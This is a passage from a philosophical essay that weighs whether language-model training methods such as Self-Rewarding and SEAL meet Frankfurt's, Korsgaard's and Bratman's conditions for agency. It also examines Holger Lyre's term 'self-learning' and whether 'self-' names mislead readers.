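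Frankfurt's condition concerns desires about desires. In 1971 he argued that people, unlike other animals, want to have certain desires and not others, and care which ones move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature with no preference about which desires it acts on a "wanton", and he allowed that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants. In his view, people exercise free will when they make the desires they act on match the ones they want to act on. He adds, in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, that a person lacks this freedom if the match is "only a happy chance".

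A functional version would treat a tendency to give certain answers as a stand-in for a desire. M1 would then need to evaluate its tendencies and bring about the ones it favours. But M1 evaluates single pieces of text, not its tendencies. Its high score for a response isn't a preference about how M1 itself should answer, just as a teacher can give a pupil's sonnet full marks without wanting to write sonnets.

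High scores do make such answers more common, as a desire about one's desires is supposed to do, but only because the researchers chose to train the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose a programmer swapped the two responses in every preference pair, so that DPO trained the model towards its lowest-scoring answers. M1 would write and score answers exactly as before, but M2 would be worse by M1's own scoring. Nothing M1 does in the procedure would prevent or detect this. In the actual experiment, M2's behaviour matches M1's scores because the researchers arranged it, so the match is accidental as far as M1's own contribution goes.

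M1 couldn't reject any part of the standard either. The judging prompt, which Yuan and colleagues adapted from earlier work, still includes that work's reminder to use "web search knowledge as necessary", although they note in a footnote that their model can't search the web.

SEAL falls further short of Frankfurt's condition. The model writes notes or picks a learning rate, but it does not evaluate the resulting model, which is scored on test questions and puzzles.

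In his later articles, Frankfurt asked what makes a higher-order desire the person's own. According to Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions*, Frankfurt answered that people identify wholeheartedly with some elements of their will and not with others. A functional sign of wholeheartedness might be giving the same verdict when the question comes up again. M1's scores varied between attempts, and in the CREAM experiments successive checkpoints often ranked the same responses differently. People waver too, so this is only weak evidence against wholeheartedness, but it doesn't support the idea that the scores reflect a settled standpoint.

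Stable approval wouldn't be enough by itself. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to want the drug. On Scanlon's reading, the addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but he lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he approves of the desire that moves him. A model trained to be polite and to approve of politeness could be in the same position. So could a well-brought-up child, until she can question her upbringing and act on what she concludes.

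In a 1989 article on personal identity and the unity of agency, Korsgaard argued that a person has to act as one agent because she has only one body to act with. If she wants both to stay and to leave, she has to decide which to do. Korsgaard later called this "self-constitution", since a person who settles conflicts between her desires according to a principle makes herself the author of what she does. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes self-constitution as an "intrapersonal task", in contrast to answering other people's demands for justification.

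Her condition, then, is that the agent resolves its own conflicts. SEAL's model doesn't need to choose between its lists, because the script tries each one on a separate copy of the model. A person deciding between five ways to study for tomorrow's exam does have to choose, because they can't try them all and keep the best result.

In Self-Rewarding, M1 may write one answer that recommends cold water for a wine stain and another that recommends hot. A person treating the stain would have to choose between them. M1's scores determine which answer wins, but M1 never encounters the conflict, because it scores each answer in a separate prompt without seeing the others, and a script compares the average scores.

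Bratman's account of agency focuses on how people act over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists three features of human agents: they reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting long enough to finish what they begin. According to his *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), a plan not only predicts the future but also settles a question about it, raises the problem of how to carry out the plan, and rules out solutions that don't fit. A woman who has decided to take a Greek exam in June needs to find a tutor by spring and will probably turn down a cruise in May.

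In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the model makes something like a small plan when it chooses the learning rate and number of training passes for its next fine-tuning run. But its choices for one puzzle don't bind its choices for another. The notes it wrote on a new passage also included nothing to help it retain earlier ones, whereas a student planning her revision would set aside time for old chapters.

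In Self-Rewarding, M2 inherits M1's tendencies through the parameters, but it inherits no decision that it has to follow or reconsider. The researchers do have a plan in Bratman's sense, because their decision to train in several rounds raised the problem of finding enough prompts and ruled out pairs with tied scores.

Software could meet Bratman's condition functionally. A program that writes a list of steps, checks each new action against the list and revises it only for a stated reason would come close. A training method could conceivably meet functional versions of all three conditions if the model read a report on its own tendencies, decided which to keep, planned several rounds of training, and stopped any run that departed from the plan. Philosophers who think agency requires consciousness could still deny that such a model governs itself. That disagreement doesn't affect the verdict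 on Self-Rewarding or SEAL, which fail the functional conditions too.

### What Lyre meant by "self-learning"

In the dispute over Holger Lyre's term "self-learning", *Do LMMs really train themselves?* charges that Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, thought a model sets its own learning goal. The charge rests on the critic's account of Lyre's discussion of his paper on language models on 3 April 2024 at HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart with a philosophy department. HLRS's notice of the event, *April 3rd*, encouraged people to read the paper first.

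In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) argues that language models have some grasp of meaning because they form internal models of the world. He follows three well-known computer scientists in describing self-supervised learning as training to "fill in the blanks". He doesn't say that the model chooses the blanks, the goal or the rule for changing its parameters.

An earlier paper by Lyre, *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is more direct evidence against the charge. It defines self-learning as a system's ability to exploit or explore training data by itself, or to generate the data, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself. This definition combines the automatic sense of "self-" with the data-source sense, and it doesn't include agency. Lyre also notes that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, still has a "special target function", which he calls a clear limitation. He therefore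 knew that the system's designers had given it its goal. He might have said something different in Stuttgart four years later, but his published work gives little reason to think so.

The critic's more modest objection, that Lyre's term covers too much, is stronger. In a 2020 paper, Lyre calls self-supervised learning "largely congruent" with self-learning and also counts self-play as self-learning, although the data for self-supervised learning come from people and the data for self-play come from the program. Lyre then lists self-learning as one of six "self-x-capacities", alongside self-repairing, self-replicating, self-exploratory, self-explanatory and self-conscious. Lyre presents the list as a first attempt and treats the six as separate dimensions, but a training procedure and self-consciousness look related mostly because their names share a prefix.

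The two also disagree about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Lyre contrasts its built-in heuristics with MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play. The critic replies that the rate at which a training program hides words is just as much a built-in heuristic. People chose both, but Deep Blue's heuristics contain far more knowledge. Its designers drew on grandmasters' judgment of which positions were good, while a rule to hide 15% of the words contains no information about what any word means. Lyre's contrast therefore correctly identifies where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't show that MuZero did anything more on its own behalf than Deep Blue. Lyre himself allows that, on Wittgenstein's view of games as shared social practices, MuZero doesn't really play chess.

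The critic also suspects that the explanation is circular: if "self-learning" means learning that extracts the world's causal structure, it can't explain how models come to represent that structure. This objection doesn't affect Lyre's main evidence, because that evidence comes from studies of trained models. One study he cites found that the relations between colours, as people perceive them, can be reconstructed from the data of models without visual input. That finding would be just as relevant to his conclusion if he called the training "next-word prediction" throughout.

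### Whether the names mislead

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long tested claims by replacing a suggestive word with a dull one. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands anything. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a related complaint about machine-learning papers, objecting to technical terms, such as "curiosity" and "thought vectors", whose everyday meanings suggest claims that the papers haven't argued for.

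Most of what the "self-" papers claim passes McDermott's test. If Yuan and colleagues had called their method G0034 instead of Self-Rewarding, they could still have reported the same improvements in answering and judging. SEAL's "self-edits" could be renamed "generated training material" without changing any result. The new names would remove the impression that the model wanted the reward or decided to adapt, but the papers don't argue for either.

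Researchers can reply that technical prefixes don't mislead anyone in the field. Statisticians call a model "autoregressive" if it predicts each value in a series from earlier ones. "Auto-" comes from the Greek for "self", but as the critic of Lyre remarks, nobody in statistics would say that such models do anything themselves. Programmers likewise talk about "killing" "child" processes without taking either word literally.

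This reply works best where the everyday meaning is absurd, as with "child process", which nobody takes literally. "Self-rewarding" is more likely to mislead because it is partly true. The model does produce the scores that serve as its reward, and a reader has to know about the rubric, the script and the human rankings to see how the name is inaccurate.

Some specialists also misread the prefix and soon took Self-Instruct to mean learning from a teacher model. Their mistake was about where the data came from, not about agency. Alpaca's popularity probably caused it more than the name did, though the name didn't prevent it.

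The evidence that such names make people believe in agency is weaker. Lyre is the most obvious example, but his papers don't support that reading. The critic's advice that philosophers be careful about equating their own rich concepts with "perhaps innocuous technical terms" is sensible even if Lyre didn't make that mistake.

An experiment could measure the name's effect on readers. Two groups would get the same accurate description of Yuan and colleagues' method, one under the name "Self-Rewarding Language Models" and the other under "Rubric-Scored Training". Both would then say who decided what counts as a good response. If more readers in the "self-rewarding" group credited the model, the name would be responsible. The experiment would need to include machine-learning researchers as well as outsiders, because the reply about technical prefixes is a claim about researchers.
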